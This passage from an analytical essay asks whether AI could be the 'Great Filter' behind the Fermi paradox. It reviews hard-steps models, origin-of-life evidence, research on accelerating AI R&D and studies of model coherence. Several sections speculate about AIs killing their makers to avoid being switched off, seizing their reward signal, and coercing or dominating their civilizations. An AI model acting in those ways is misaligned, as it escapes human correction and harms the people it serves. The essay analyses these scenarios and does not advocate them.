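In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and two colleagues challenge the whole model. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. The four scientists offer other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

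An evolutionary step that looks unique may have happened several times without our knowing. For example, the chloroplasts of plants go back to a single event more than a billion years ago, in which a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and kept it. This looked unique until biologists studied *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If a group that small had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly have missed it.

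Or the first organisms to take an evolutionary step may have prevented others from taking it. The first to use sunlight to make oxygen could have outcompeted later rivals before those rivals became good at it. Organisms can also destroy the conditions they arose in. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to start, and then filled it with oxygen.

Carter was puzzled by our late arrival because he found it hard to think of a reason why evolution should have been greatly delayed, but geologists can point to a lack of oxygen. Oxygen was too scarce for eukaryotic cells and animals until about 2.2 billion years ago, when half of Earth's history was over. It did not reach a reliable level for humans until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of that history. An open fire needs even more oxygen than a human does, at least 88% of the present amount, so an industrial civilization could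 hardly have arisen much sooner. On this view, we are late because the planet took a long time to become suitable, and other planets like ours should tend to produce something like us once they are old enough.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to refute the hard-steps model. They accept that the rise of oxygen could have been improbable, in which case the hard step would be geological, and that Earth may have started with an unusual size or composition. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version where the last transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen. This change made fast evolution look more likely, but more than 60% of the probability still lay on rates that give a planet less than one chance in a trillion. As before, much of that comes from the long waiting times the prior allows.

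Watson, who has worked on the hard-steps model for many years, now takes a position in between. Watson keeps the hard steps but adds long delays while the planet adjusts to each one. If these delays add up to D, the expected time of the last step becomes

(nH + D) / (n + 1)

With a delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. One is the appearance of humans. For the others, Watson favours oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell, and thinks the origin of life may have been easy.

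For the Great Filter, the number of hard steps matters less than how hard they were. If there are 10²² suitable planets, and each has a one in a hundred chance of passing each of three hard steps, there would still be 10¹⁶ civilizations like ours, and almost the whole filter would lie ahead of them. If the chance is one in a hundred million at each step, there would probably be none. Both cases fit the hard-steps model, which implies that species like ours are uncommon, but not that they are uncommon enough to explain the silence.

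If Mills and colleagues are right and Earth's starting conditions are fairly ordinary, species like ours could be very common. They treat this as a problem for the Great Filter, which they think depends on the hard-steps model. But Hanson's argument requires only that some step be improbable. If all the early steps were easy, explaining the silence would require a very strong late filter, and an AI filter would be a serious candidate.

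### How quickly life began

The most common objection to placing the filter at the origin of life is that life began so early in Earth's history. Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest fossils are 3.7 billion years old, and carbon that may come from living things is 4.1 billion years old. Moody and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, date the last common ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago, by comparing genes that had duplicated before it lived. They infer that it was already complex, with around 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, and that it lived among other microbes.

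An early start is weaker evidence than it seems, for Carter's reason. If evolution usually needs about four billion years to get from microbes to astronomers, then astronomers will find that life on their planet started early, however rarely life starts. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from dead matter.) With the usual dates, the odds in favour of a fast process over a slow one are at least

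T / 2t

where T is the lifespan of Earth's biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the delay between the first oceans and the first evidence of life. The fossils give odds of 3.8 to 1 and the carbon gives 8.7 to 1. The common ancestor gives 13 to 1, which passes the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. Roughly speaking, if life had started through a slow and lucky process, it would have started that early only about one time in thirteen.

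This calculation includes only one slow step after the origin of life, the emergence of intelligence. If there were more, life would have had to start even earlier to leave time for them, so an early start would be less surprising. With four hard steps in all, a lucky start would fall in the first 200 million years about one time in seven. This is a rough extension of Kipping's reasoning, but it shows that the hard-steps debate also affects the evidence about life's origin.

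The date could also be wrong, as Kipping acknowledges. It comes from a molecular clock, which estimates ages from genetic differences, and these estimates do not always match the geological evidence. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, notes that some molecular clocks date oxygen-producing photosynthesis to between 3.5 and 3.2 billion years ago, while most geological evidence indicates that it came later.

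*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tries to remove the selection effect. It argues that we should consider the Earth before life began, when it was a typical lifeless planet of its kind. With equal prior probabilities for a fast and a slow start to life, this gives a probability above 91% that life starts fast on such planets. But Bostrom's point that observers cannot treat their own planet as a random draw applies whichever date we consider.

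The latest paper, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), is more cautious. It shows that the formulas Brewer and Kipping had published earlier are compatible, and differ only in which facts each counts as new evidence. Under both formulas, the rate at which life appears could still be very low. If life took half a billion years to appear, the evidence favors the best-fitting rate over an arbitrarily low one by a factor of only about 3 to 7, depending on the formula. They argue that our existence adds little, because it rules out only rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

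Factors like these are small compared with an uncertainty of 200 orders of magnitude, but they still matter. Sandberg and colleagues put half of their initial probability on planets that typically produce life at least once and half on planets that typically do not. Odds of 13 to 1 in favor of the first half would cut the initial 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe to about 5%, and odds of 7 to 1 would cut it to about 10%. These rough figures don't yet account for the silent sky. Evidence that life starts easily can lower the estimate this much because the main version of the model puts nearly all the uncertainty into the origin of life. If life does start easily, an early filter would require one of the later steps to be extremely improbable.

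Life's early start is still compatible with a different kind of early filter, however. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) points out that a rare step may have to happen quickly if it competes with an easier one that is a dead end. Simpler genetic systems, for example, may arise readily but never lead to anything complex. If one of these usually takes over a planet first, our kind of life can only have started early, so its early start would not show that it is common.

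We may eventually learn more from laboratory chemistry than from dates. Many researchers think that early life used RNA both to store information and to speed up reactions, which requires an RNA molecule that can copy RNA. Those known previously were long. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible RNA sequences of 200 units, so if only one of them worked, it would never arise by chance on any planet. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found one with only 45 units in pools of random sequences. There are about 10²⁷ sequences of that length, and one copy of each would weigh about 30 tonnes, a small amount on the scale of a planet. The team infers that such molecules are more common among possible sequences than people had thought.

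This is evidence against the most extreme estimates, but it does not show that life starts easily. The molecule copies itself in ice from ready-made three-unit building blocks, with a yield of about 0.2% in 72 days. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome* (2026) argues that even 40 to 50 units might be too long to have formed spontaneously on the early Earth. Overall, the origin of life now looks like a weaker candidate for the entire filter than it did in 2018. The eukaryotic cell and the other later steps are less affected, because an early start for microbes is weak evidence about them.

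### Whether finding life would be bad news

If life does start easily, we are more likely to find it elsewhere, and Bostrom's worry about such a discovery becomes more pressing. The three priors that Verendel and Häggström tried show why the answer depends on one's assumptions about r (the chance of reaching amoebas), s (the chance of getting from there to us) and q. They treat the silence as N planets that all failed, which multiplies the prior probability of any combination of values by

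(1 − rsq)^N

This is close to zero unless rsq is about 1/N or less. Finding primitive life on another planet multiplies the result by r, so it favours high values of r.

Their uniform prior treats the three chances as independent and makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each. They think this gives too little weight to small values. It gives r a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ of being below 10⁻⁵⁰, although life might well need a chance assembly that rare. Their log-uniform prior also treats the chances as independent, but makes every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 equally likely. Under both priors, discovering life elsewhere would lower the expected value of q. It would raise the estimate of r, and since the product must stay tiny, the estimates of s and q would have to fall. Finding a civilization at our level would be much worse news, because it would raise the estimates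 of both r and s, leaving only q to account for the tiny product.

The remaining prior is also log-uniform but forces r, s and q to be equal, so finding life raises the expected value of all three. Verendel and Häggström show that exact equality is not necessary, because the expected value of q still rises when they mix in a little of the uniform prior to make every combination possible.

They do not report how reassuring this would be, but it can be calculated. With 10²² planets and this prior, the expected value of q given the silence alone is about 1 in 5 billion. Finding primitive life would raise it to about 1 in 40 million.

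## What could stop every superintelligence

An all-AI filter can explain the silence only if it stops both the rogue AI that outlives its makers and the loyal AI of a species that wants to settle the Galaxy. People have proposed several possible causes. Superintelligence may be impossible to build, or civilizations may die shortly before they build it. The machines may perish along with their makers, fail to survive the journey between stars, or stay small. The AI's goals should make little difference in any of these cases, but each cause would have to work almost every time.

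### Why separate causes are not enough

Suppose that ten civilizations have reached the point of building AI, and that each had a 27% chance of ending up silent for reasons of its own. The chance that all ten are silent is

0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million. Now suppose instead that there is a 27% chance that one shared cause, such as a law of physics, keeps everybody silent. The chance that all ten are silent is then at least 27%, and it would be just as high for ten billion. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two cases widens very quickly as the number of civilizations grows.

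| Civilizations that reach AI | All silent, if each has a separate 27% chance | All silent, if each has a separate 99% chance | All silent, if one shared cause has a 27% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 in a million | 90% | 27% |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁵⁷ | 37% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁵⁶⁹ | 1 in 23,000 | 27% |

A thousand civilizations is a small number compared with the roughly 10¹⁶ that have existed in the earlier illustration, where one suitable planet in a million reaches our level.

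If the civilizations exist, their silence is evidence for a shared cause. Suppose we start by giving a shared cause a 1% chance, and give the other 99% to separate causes that each have a 27% chance of silencing a civilization. After finding ten civilizations silent, we should put the shared cause above 99.9%. If there never were ten civilizations, there is nothing for either kind of cause to explain, and we return to an early filter as the explanation for the silent sky.

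### Perhaps nobody can build one

If superintelligence is impossible, nobody can build an aligned or a misaligned one. Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* reaches this possibility by arguing that AI could easily colonize the universe once it existed, so the filter must come before anyone can develop it. If AI were easy, we might already have built it or be about to, so either the filter is behind us or AI is hard.

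The difficulty of building superintelligence could explain the silent sky only if practically no species ever managed it. If a typical species needed ten thousand years to get from computers to superintelligence, that would be a short delay compared with the billions of years' head start that many planets have had over ours.

That was easier to believe in 2014 than it is now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

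AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company, which then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further.

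Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to multiply the work of human researchers by roughly ten to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The multiple is much higher than two because progress also depends on bigger training runs and on computing power for experiments, neither of which AI labour can replace directly. If this kind of acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gets to superintelligence within a year.

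Others draw weaker conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then continue to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't slowed progress so far, but it still could. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the trend implies that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it handles in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those it handles at Google. AI is also weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable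 Tasks* (2026).

These are disagreements about years or decades. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which takes a year and a half at METR's rate. Naam finds that the horizon in real work is growing much more slowly, but even at a tenth of METR's rate, five doublings would take only about fifteen years. A stall in AI progress could explain the silent sky only if it happened on every planet, somewhere above today's systems and below a machine that can run its own industry, and lasted for billions of years.

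It is hard to see what would impose a ceiling on AI. As the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio point out in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024), chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of organic brains, but those limits don't apply to computers. A ceiling, if it existed, would explain well why AI would stop advancing in every civilization, but the evidence for one was never strong and is now much weaker.

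### Dying on the threshold

Species may tend to die out just before they build AI, even if building it is not especially hard. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested this as a third option and concluded that humanity would probably go extinct within about fifty years. In this scenario, the AI's goals would make no difference because no AI would ever exist.

Another reader replied that a danger appearing only at this stage would have to come from technology, and that civilizations will invent things in different orders. The filter would be strong only if nearly every civilization invented the deadly technology directly before superintelligence. AI-powered weapons are the obvious candidate, and the AI-driven war Garrett describes is a filter of this type.

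Earth's history fits poorly with a constant yearly risk of destruction. Suppose the risky period lasts a century and one civilization in a million survives it. The risk would then be about 13% a year. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and at that rate its chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 60,000. This is limited evidence, since we could only observe a history in which we survived, but a danger that comes only at the end of the period fits our experience better. If AI progress is nearly as fast as METR's figures suggest, there isn't much time left for such a danger to appear.

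In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the earth scientist Walton argues that a civilization is most interconnected just before it leaves its home planet. Earlier, people lacked the means to harm everyone at once, and later, the distances of space will protect them from each other. Extinction may well be most likely at this stage, but it does not follow that it is nearly certain. Walton doubts that nuclear war destroys civilizations reliably enough to be the filter, since regular major wars did not stop us from reaching the Moon.

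A gentler version has the same timing problem. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that intelligent species stop having enough children once they have medicine, contraception and other things they would rather do. If fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, Dougan's model projects a population of about 10 million by 2500 and fewer than 10,000 by around 3000. At 0.6, the population falls below 10,000 in 2434.

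Even the faster decline takes four centuries, much longer than most people now expect AI to take. The decline would also have to include everybody, because a small community that kept having large families, generation after generation, would eventually make up most of the population. Dougan notes that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility trend, but that evidence covers a few decades and one species.

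### When the machines die with their makers

If civilizations do live to build superintelligence, perhaps it destroys both them and itself. Walton finds it contrived to suppose that an AI kills its makers and then comes to its own end before it can colonize the Galaxy, since this requires two separate disasters in the right order every time. Walton thinks it is more reasonable that a single event kills both, but still prefers the explanation that we are the first civilization in the Galaxy to get this far.

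Walton does not say what the single event would be, but a commenter on *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* notes that advanced AIs would face existential risks of their own. They might destroy themselves and everything around them in a war between AIs, or in an accident with some powerful technology. Alignment would not protect an AI from being destroyed in such a war or accident.

A commenter on Walton's post suggests that every civilization may first build something like a language model, which learns enough from its makers to destroy them but still makes things up in unfamiliar situations. Eventually one of these errors kills the AI. This is pure speculation, as the commenter says, but it is the right kind of explanation because it gives all early AIs a shared cause of failure instead of relying on separate accidents. But a superintelligence should be good at finding and repairing its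 own flaws, which weakens the explanation.

Wars tend to have winners, and an AI can keep copies of itself in places where its makers could not live. To explain the silent sky, a disaster would have to destroy every copy on the planet, in orbit and on nearby moons without distant astronomers being able to notice.

Whatever stops every superintelligence would also have to act soon. Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from machines that can maintain and extend an industry beyond Earth. A superintelligence would presumably need less time. But even if it needed two centuries and had a 90% chance of destroying itself in each, one in a hundred would survive. If there have been even a few thousand such AIs, dozens would have survived, far too many to explain the silent sky.

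### When nothing survives the journey

The distance between stars could stop any AI, whatever its goals. A commenter on Armstrong's post wondered why so few people take this explanation seriously. The commenter argued that everything that reproduces on Earth is surrounded by materials and energy, while a starship would have to run on its own supplies for thousands of years in a hostile environment and then start up an industry in an unfamiliar place. The commenter added that our own probes mostly fail within decades.

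In 2014, another participant replied that the two Voyager probes, built in the 1970s to reach Jupiter and Saturn, were still sending back signals. They had been flying for 37 years. At 1% of the speed of light, a trip to the nearest star would take about 425 years, more than ten times as long. Keeping a probe working that long is a serious engineering problem, but a superintelligence might have millions of years to work on it and could still succeed if most of its probes failed.

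The energy an AI would need depends on how far it goes. *Eternity in Six Hours* estimates that six hours of the Sun's output could send forty probes to every galaxy within reach. The participants argued over this estimate. The sceptic pointed out that this equals 15 billion years of humanity's present energy use, and that gathering it would take structures around a star, which we ought to be able to see elsewhere. Reaching nearby stars takes much less energy. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of only 12.5 gigawatt-hours. There are about 10,000 target stars within 100 light-years, so a civilization could send a probe to each by launching one a year for ten thousand years. If each probe that arrived built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

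Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper by Kipping that extends the puzzle to other galaxies. Kipping asks why, if probes could fill our Galaxy within 650,000 years, machines haven't also spread between galaxies, since they should be able to survive the trip. If they can, a travel barrier has to explain the silence of machines from other galaxies as well as from our own.

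In a milder version, travel is possible but expansion eventually stops. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that colonization might work like percolation, the way water seeps through porous rock. In his model, colonists can travel only so far, and each new colony has some chance of never founding another. As a simplified example, if each colony founds 0.9 new ones on average, the expansion ends after about ten colonies, counting the first. If the average is 1.1, it can continue without limit.

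Percolation explains the silent sky better if the colonists are living beings than if they are AI. As a reader of Armstrong's post objected, the model assumes that each colony decides independently. If an AI copies its goals faithfully and its first colony decides to spread, nearly all the others will too. Only the limit on distance would still apply, which is the physical barrier already discussed.

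A travel barrier explains why nobody has come here, but it does not prevent an AI from rebuilding its own solar system. We would also have to explain why we see no nearby stars surrounded by energy collectors. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because the search evidence is limited. A survey Ivliev cites, made with the WISE infrared telescope, found no galaxy whose inhabitants were obviously turning most of its starlight into waste heat, but a survey of whole galaxies could easily miss an AI confined to one star.

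So the barrier could account for the whole silence almost on its own. But it has no independent evidence behind it, because everything we know about physics suggests that slow travel between stars is possible. Still, an early commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must be true, so we should not dismiss an idea such as "we've misunderstood astrophysics" just because it sounds unlikely.

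### When every AI stays small or quiet

Rees and Livio expect machines to outlive their makers by billions of years and move into deep space, but they deny that this makes the silence much more puzzling. Natural selection rewarded aggression and expansion in living things, they argue, but machines that design their own successors are not shaped by it and so need not be expansionist. Such machines might last for a billion years, "maybe leading quiet, contemplative lives". The same article also suggests that machines might prefer zero gravity for building massive artifacts, which would be easier to detect.

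Walton replies that machines cannot easily escape natural selection. Evolution requires variation, inheritance and non-random selection among variants, and software already has all three. Suppose an AI tried to keep its copies identical across the Galaxy. News travels no faster than light, so a copy 10,000 light-years away would be working from information at least 10,000 years old. It would also have to adapt to local materials and energy. The copies would come to differ, and those best at spreading would become the most common. Walton adds that even if superintelligences preferred to stay at home, somebody could send out self-copying machines too simple to have preferences.

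This argument shows that expansion would be hard to stop once it had begun, but is less convincing that it would begin. Walton concedes that an AI determined to avoid evolution could do so by never expanding, which is roughly what Rees and Livio have in mind. Their claim that machines *need not* expand, however, is too weak to explain the silence, which requires that practically none of them do.

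Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, uses evolution to reach the opposite conclusion to Walton. Vallstrom argues that AIs that evolve will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do, and that as a society grows richer and safer, cooperation becomes more advantageous while further resources bring less benefit. Evolution would then give AIs a common reason to limit their expansion. But a cooperative AI might still want to settle empty systems, where there is nobody to harm. Returns also do not diminish for every goal, since an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value each additional one equally.

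In a 2026 article on the rationality of AI, which Ivliev summarizes, Sergey Popov argues that good judgment could keep every superintelligence from spreading through the Galaxy. He expects civilizations to hand more of their strategic decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. If they want to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige and romance, a rational AI adviser will talk them out of it.

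Ivliev agrees about prestige, but argues that a rational AI would want backups. Let V be the value that a civilization places on its own survival, p the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys everything in one place, and c the cost of keeping copies elsewhere. Backups are worthwhile if

pV > c

One of Ivliev's 12.5 gigawatt-hour probes every year would take about one part in seven billion of the energy used by a 10¹⁶-watt civilization. If the civilization values survival as much as its entire energy budget, even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would justify the programme. Ivliev does not claim that every civilization would agree, but a few would be enough.

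The formula leaves out the possibility that the backups themselves become dangerous. Walton's argument implies that distant copies will drift away from the original, and a copy with different goals and a solar system of its own could be a formidable rival. If r is the chance per billion years that a backup turns on its maker and destroys it, a rough version of the condition becomes

(p − r)V > c

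When r is larger than p, backups are a bad idea no matter how few resources they take. This would give both aligned and misaligned AIs a strategic reason to stay at home, because it follows from the speed of light and the difficulty of controlling anything at a distance.

The risk that self-copying probes would drift from their maker's goals and become a threat is one of the better candidates, but the argument has gaps. Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled copying is a major risk, yet expects a careful AI to limit how often its probes can replicate and to set conditions under which they shut down. An archive or a telescope that cannot copy itself poses little threat to anyone. Some goals would also survive a good deal of drift. An AI that wanted the Galaxy to be full of life of any kind might not mind if its descendants disagreed with it.

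Ivliev expects that any civilization with self-extending industry in space would expand with small probes, little waste heat and rare communication, and that telescopes would probably miss it. This could fully explain the silence only if every site, out of up to a billion, stayed inconspicuous for billions of years, including those whose goals had drifted. Ivliev also thinks we should expect to find a few old artifacts in or near the solar system if such an expansion had ever reached us.

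In Dougan's account, machines stay quiet because they are unconscious tools that stop once their makers have died out. But a machine does not have to be conscious to keep going. The Voyager probes would keep running for a while if humans vanished tomorrow, and a self-repairing factory with instructions to build more factories could last much longer. A species in slow decline would also have centuries to decide what its machines should do afterwards, and some would surely want them to continue. Dougan also infers from the silence that machines cannot become conscious. That conclusion follows only if many civilizations have existed and built capable machines.

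*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* takes a much darker view of how an AI might keep a civilization small. It argues that any civilization needs enormous amounts of computation to expand into space, and will use that computation to build a general AI long before then, because AI offers a more immediate benefit. Left to themselves, its members would never agree to stay small. So if humanity is not the first to get this far, AI must be holding civilizations back by killing, persuading or coercing its makers. The post considers coercion the most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and an AI that killed its makers would still have to choose not to expand.

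A single AI in control of its planet could stop all of Hanson's few willing colonists, but each planet's AI would still decide independently. If each of ten dominant AIs has a 27% chance of preferring to stay small, the chance that all ten do is again two in a million. A reader of the post raised a similar objection, that we see no traces of large AI civilizations either, whether or not they dominate anyone. The author replied that a dominant AI would make the empty sky less surprising because it could keep to one consistent policy. That is true, but there would still have to be some reason for different AIs to choose the same policy.

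*Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* argues that superintelligences don't expand aggressively because doing so is a losing strategy. The post infers this from the silence. Its reasoning is that humanity went from primitive computers to the idea of AI in about a century, so some civilization must have built a superintelligence in the past 13.8 billion years, yet none has taken over the Galaxy. The argument assumes that there have been other civilizations, which the early-filter hypothesis denies. It would be more convincing if we knew, independently of the silence, why expansion loses. Fear of a predator like the one Bailey suggests would be a reason, but we would still have to explain why we don't see the predator.

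A physical or strategic cause that all AIs share therefore explains the silence much better than a long series of separate decisions not to expand. A physical barrier is the more dependable of the two, because if interstellar travel is impossible, even an AI that hasn't realized this will fail when it tries. If expansion is merely unwise, an AI that doesn't realize it may expand for millions of years, long enough for us to see it.

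## What could stop only misaligned superintelligences

A physical barrier stops every AI, whatever its goals, so a filter that stops only misaligned AIs has to depend on their goals, either directly or through somebody who reacts to them.

It is hard to identify a filter that would stop only misaligned AIs, because whether an AI is aligned depends on its makers as well as on the AI. Two species could build identical machines whose goal is to fill the Galaxy with temples, one because it wanted temples and the other by mistake while seeking a cure for a disease. The machines would travel equally well and last equally long, but only the first would be aligned. A filter therefore can't act on misalignment itself. It has to act through some trait that usually comes with misalignment and that destroys the AI or keeps it at home. The candidates are unstable goals, goals that an AI can satisfy at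 home, a habit of fighting rivals, and behaviour that provokes an older neighbour.

### Unstable goals

Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, points out that an AI can have worse problems than the wrong goal. Its goal might change whenever the AI examines it, contradict itself, or stop making sense once the AI learns more about the world, much as a person devoted to saving souls would not know what to do after concluding that souls don't exist. Most AIs like this would fail harmlessly. But developers will keep trying to make them work, and may build one that is stable enough to become very powerful but still unstable enough to destroy itself and its makers. Raiden notes that humans have also gained a lot of power by reasoning, despite serious flaws.

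A commenter replied that such an AI could send out self-copying probes before it broke down. The probes would be too simple to have a crisis of their own and would go on filling the Galaxy without it. Raiden answered that an increasingly insane AI would probably acquire destructive weapons long before it could build good probes, and that a probe clever enough to settle other systems might be clever enough to fail in the same way. The commenter found it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fail before launching anything. For there to be a 50% chance of that, each AI could have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of launching a probe. The probes might not need to be starships. The commenter guessed that machines able to copy themselves on comets would drift between comets and spread through the Galaxy in about a billion years.

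Raiden also suggested that unstable AIs of different designs might converge on similar behaviour. Such convergence would supply the shared cause the hypothesis needs, but the post gives no reason to expect it.

Today's models provide some evidence on whether AIs become more or less coherent as they grow more capable. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that the usual fear of misaligned AI assumes a "supercoherent" machine that pursues one goal relentlessly, whereas humans, the cleverest creatures we know, are a hot mess of changing and self-defeating aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

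error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's errors into bias, where it gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance, where its wrong answers differ. They call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence. In tests on science questions, programming and AI safety, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

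That conclusion has drawn a lot of criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. It also objects that the measure is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. In a reply, the Hot Mess team agreed that it had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a better name for its measure than "coherence". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experimental results could be explained by factors unrelated to the models being tested.

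Other ways of measuring coherence give different results. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test, with 100 outcomes from that paper's collection, each rewritten in seven versions from worst to best. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative stays the same. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, passed.

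| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason helped models of every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. This contradicts Hägele and colleagues less than it seems to, because they also found that a larger reasoning budget usually makes a model slightly more coherent. Incoherence is associated instead with a model's own tendency to think for unusually long about a question.

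None of these studies tests whether misaligned models are less coherent than aligned ones, the question that matters most for a selective filter. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, come closest. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic held an average of 1.06 positions per question. Some of the other models, which researchers had trained further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour to study misalignment, did much worse. One trained to write insecure code held about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was. Another, known for adopting the persona of Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves were as when they asked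 who it was.

The narrow training seems to have caused the incoherence more than the bad behaviour did, although at first sight the result is what the hypothesis predicts. Models trained to give politically slanted answers to economics questions were also less coherent, and mixing ordinary data into their training brought them back to normal. The team ran only a few such trials. The two least coherent models had also become worse at school mathematics, by 16 and 20 percentage points, so some of their confusion may simply be damage. A damaged model is a poor guide to a superintelligence, which would have to be good at long, difficult projects to overpower its makers.

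Companies are also working hard to remove this kind of incoherence. A commenter on the critique of the hot mess work pointed out that the industry prizes long METR time horizons, which require an AI to stay coherent for long stretches. Random errors are among the easier errors to correct. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts at a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias didn't change. Although they warn that an AI often can't undo its actions in the real world, a superintelligence could still test a probe many times before launching it.

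Incoherence would also affect aligned AI. In the blog post that accompanied the hot mess paper, a hypothetical AI has the right goal, running a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If superintelligences tend to fail like this, the aligned ones will fail too, and the filter again applies to all AI. If their makers learn to prevent such failures, the same techniques will stabilize AIs that have the wrong goal. At most, the instability hypothesis implies that an AI must keep its goals stable to remain aligned, while some misaligned AIs will be unstable. That still leaves the stable, misaligned AI that most people worry about.

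### Goals that an AI can satisfy at home

An AI that learned to maximize a reward signal might seize control of the signal and hold it at its maximum, a behavior often called wireheading. It might kill its makers to stop them from switching it off, and then have nothing left to do.

Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* raised this idea, along with other goals that have a natural end. One imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everybody's pleasure centres, blows up the Sun and shuts itself down because its goal is complete. Someone replied that an AI maximising its chance of success would also send out probes that take few resources to make, in case the Sun had survived or aliens repaired it. Another reader imagined us finding such a probe and working out that it was meant to return to a star that blew up ten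 thousand years ago and check that the star was really destroyed.

The same reply applies to an AI that has seized its reward. It can't raise the signal any further, but it can try to keep it going for longer. As a rough illustration, suppose it gets one unit of reward a year, faces a chance h of destruction each year, and discounts future reward at a rate d per year. The total it can expect is about

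1 / (h + d)

Suppose outposts around other stars would cut h from one in a hundred million to one in a billion. The outposts would make the AI's expected reward ten times as large if it doesn't discount future rewards, but would increase it by less than a millionth if it discounts them at 1% a year.

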